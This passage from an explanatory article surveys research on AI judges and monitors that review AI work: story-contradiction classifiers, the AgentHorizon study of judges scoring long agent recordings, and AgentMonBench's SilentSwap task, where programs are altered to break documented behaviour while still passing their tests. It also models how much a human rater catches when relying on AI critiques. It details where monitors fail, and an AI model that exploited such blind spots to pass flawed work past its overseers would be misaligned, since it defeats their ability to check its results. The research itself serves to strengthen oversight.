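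The activity may have reflected surprise more than contradiction. In another version of Mary's story, a friend mistakenly believed she was a vegetarian, so the cheeseburger was unexpected but consistent. The classifiers could barely tell such stories from the contradictory ones, with accuracies between 41% and 64%.

The models were also more sensitive to conflicts with a setting, such as rain in a desert, than to conflicts with a character's traits. De Langis and colleagues think the models may rely more on general knowledge than on the story. They found no such difference in people, but they compared reading times for the two kinds of sentence, not how much a contradiction slowed readers down. In a study by van Moort and colleagues, historical falsehoods slowed readers more than conflicts with the text did. AI judges and people could therefore both be worse at noticing contradictions of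 facts that exist only inside one document.

These models are small or old, and the larger ones generally did better, so the results can't show how well current leading models read stories. They are still a reason to be careful with cheap AI judges.

### How AI judges handle agent records

Tests on agents' work use much longer records and newer models. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) asked AI judges whether recordings of computer work fulfilled the user's instructions. Half of the recordings had at least 121 steps. People rather than agents recorded themselves carrying out pairs of similar instructions. The researchers then swapped the instructions within each pair, which produced examples of competent work that didn't do what the user had asked. In one example, the finished logo contained a pentagon instead of a triangle.

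Besides the models in the table, the researchers tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, Qwen 3.5 9B and two versions of Gemma 4, for a total of eleven. Some judges received the record in one request, while others used tools to inspect the parts they chose. The table gives results for 528 difficult cases.

| Judge | Correct work accepted | Wrong work rejected | Average of the two |
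|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with tools | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with tools | 65.6% | 89.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, one request | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, with tools | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one request | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |

Gemini and Qwen have almost the same average but would cause very different problems. Qwen's false positive rate is 38.5%, compared with 10.3% for Gemini, but Gemini rejects about a third of the correct work. GPT-5.5 did much better with tools, while Qwen did worse.

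Judges had particular trouble recognizing harmful side effects. In one recording, the user's project update ended up in a channel for all staff, where it didn't belong. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the work because the requested update existed, while GPT-5.5 rejected it.

Suppose GPT-5.5 with tools screens 100 runs, of which ten are wrong. At the rates in the table, it would reject nine of the wrong runs and about 25 of the correct ones. A person would then review 34 runs instead of 100, and one wrong run would go undetected. The benchmark's human reviewers averaged 15 minutes to confirm each mismatch, so at that speed screening would save over 16 hours. The real rates would differ, because the researchers chose these cases partly for their difficulty. On easier cases, the same judge averaged 92.6%.

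### Faults that tests miss

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets monitors a harder task than passing or failing a whole run. They have to find the decisions that a user should check. The paper's benchmark, AgentMonBench, has three parts with 100 examples each. In one, the monitor looks for choices that incomplete instructions left open. In another, it has to predict from the record of a real session which decision the user later objected to.

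The part called SilentSwap deals with silent defects. The researchers made five changes to each program so that it no longer did what its documentation described but still passed its existing tests. For example, a grading program that should accept only exact answers might accept any answer with a similar meaning, so its scores would no longer measure the same thing. To confirm that each change was real, the researchers also wrote a new test that the original program passed and the altered one failed.

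They compared monitors that read the material directly with monitors that used an evidence graph, which a program builds without using an AI model. The program cuts the code or agent record into pieces, notes where each came from, and groups pieces that belong to the same activity, such as a request, the agent's action and its reply. It then links related activities and selects the parts most relevant to the task. For the agent that read a limit of 40 and later typed in 65, a good graph would put both actions near each other, with references to steps 6 and 20.

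The table gives SilentSwap scores from 0 to 1, first without the graph and then with it.

| Model | Finding the changed code | Explaining the change |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.71 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.60 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.27 |
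| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.14 → 0.16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.13 → 0.16 |

On average, the graph added about 0.15 to the scores for finding the code but only 0.03 to those for explaining what had changed. The explanation scores are also less certain, because two other AI models assigned them. A monitor that finds the right lines but explains them wrongly could still help a programmer, who might see the problem at once, but it would be less useful to someone who can't read code.

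Longer records were harder for the monitors too. In the part based on real sessions, three models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of records and 42% of the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to about 53%. Longer sessions may also be harder for other reasons, but the result suggests that length is still a problem for AI judges even when they can take in all the text.

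Sun and colleagues also tried the graph in five research tasks with OpenAI's coding agent Codex. In one, a connection check had passed only because the program reused an old response. With the graph, Codex told the user that nobody had tested the live connection. In another task, Codex asked whether accuracy or recall mattered more, and the user chose accuracy. Codex had not raised these issues without the graph, but five selected cases can't show how often the graph would help.

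### What the rater still checks

When an AI chooses what to show, the rater can judge whether the reported errors are real. The rater learns much less about errors that the AI left out. Let $c$ be the AI's recall, $a$ the chance that the rater accepts a valid critique, and $h$ the rater's own recall on the errors that remain. Together they catch

$$ca + (1-c)h$$

of the errors. The table assumes that the rater accepts 95% of valid critiques, and has a recall of 48% when reading carefully, like the English students. It compares a rater who still reads everything with one who checks only what the AI flags.

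| AI's recall | Rater alone | Rater reads everything and checks critiques | Rater checks only critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 48% | 74% | 52% |
| 40% | 48% | 67% | 38% |

A careful rater who uses the weaker AI and stops reading catches fewer errors than they would with no help. But even the weaker AI would greatly help a rater as hurried as the novelists.

The formula assumes that the rater is as likely to find an error the AI missed as one it caught. If the two tend to miss the same errors, the rater adds less. Li and colleagues' automated checker found 55% of the planted errors, and the novelists averaged about 14%. Together, the checker and an average novelist would find about 61% if their misses were independent, 69% if they never found the same error, and 55% if the checker found everything the novelist did.

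Some evidence suggests that people and models make different mistakes. The checker did best on factual details, where the novelists did worst. The students in Ahuja and colleagues' study mostly overlooked details, whereas the models often misread the text. People may therefore be more useful for rejecting false alarms than for finding what a good checker missed, as was the case for the contractors who worked with CriticGPT. But both people and models could easily miss a subtle fact that appears only once in a long document.

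A team can measure how often the AI and the raters miss the same errors by planting errors and recording which ones each misses. It can also have raters read a random sample of passages that the AI didn't flag, before they see any critiques. To find conflicts between distant passages, the sample would have to consist of pairs of passages on the same subject.
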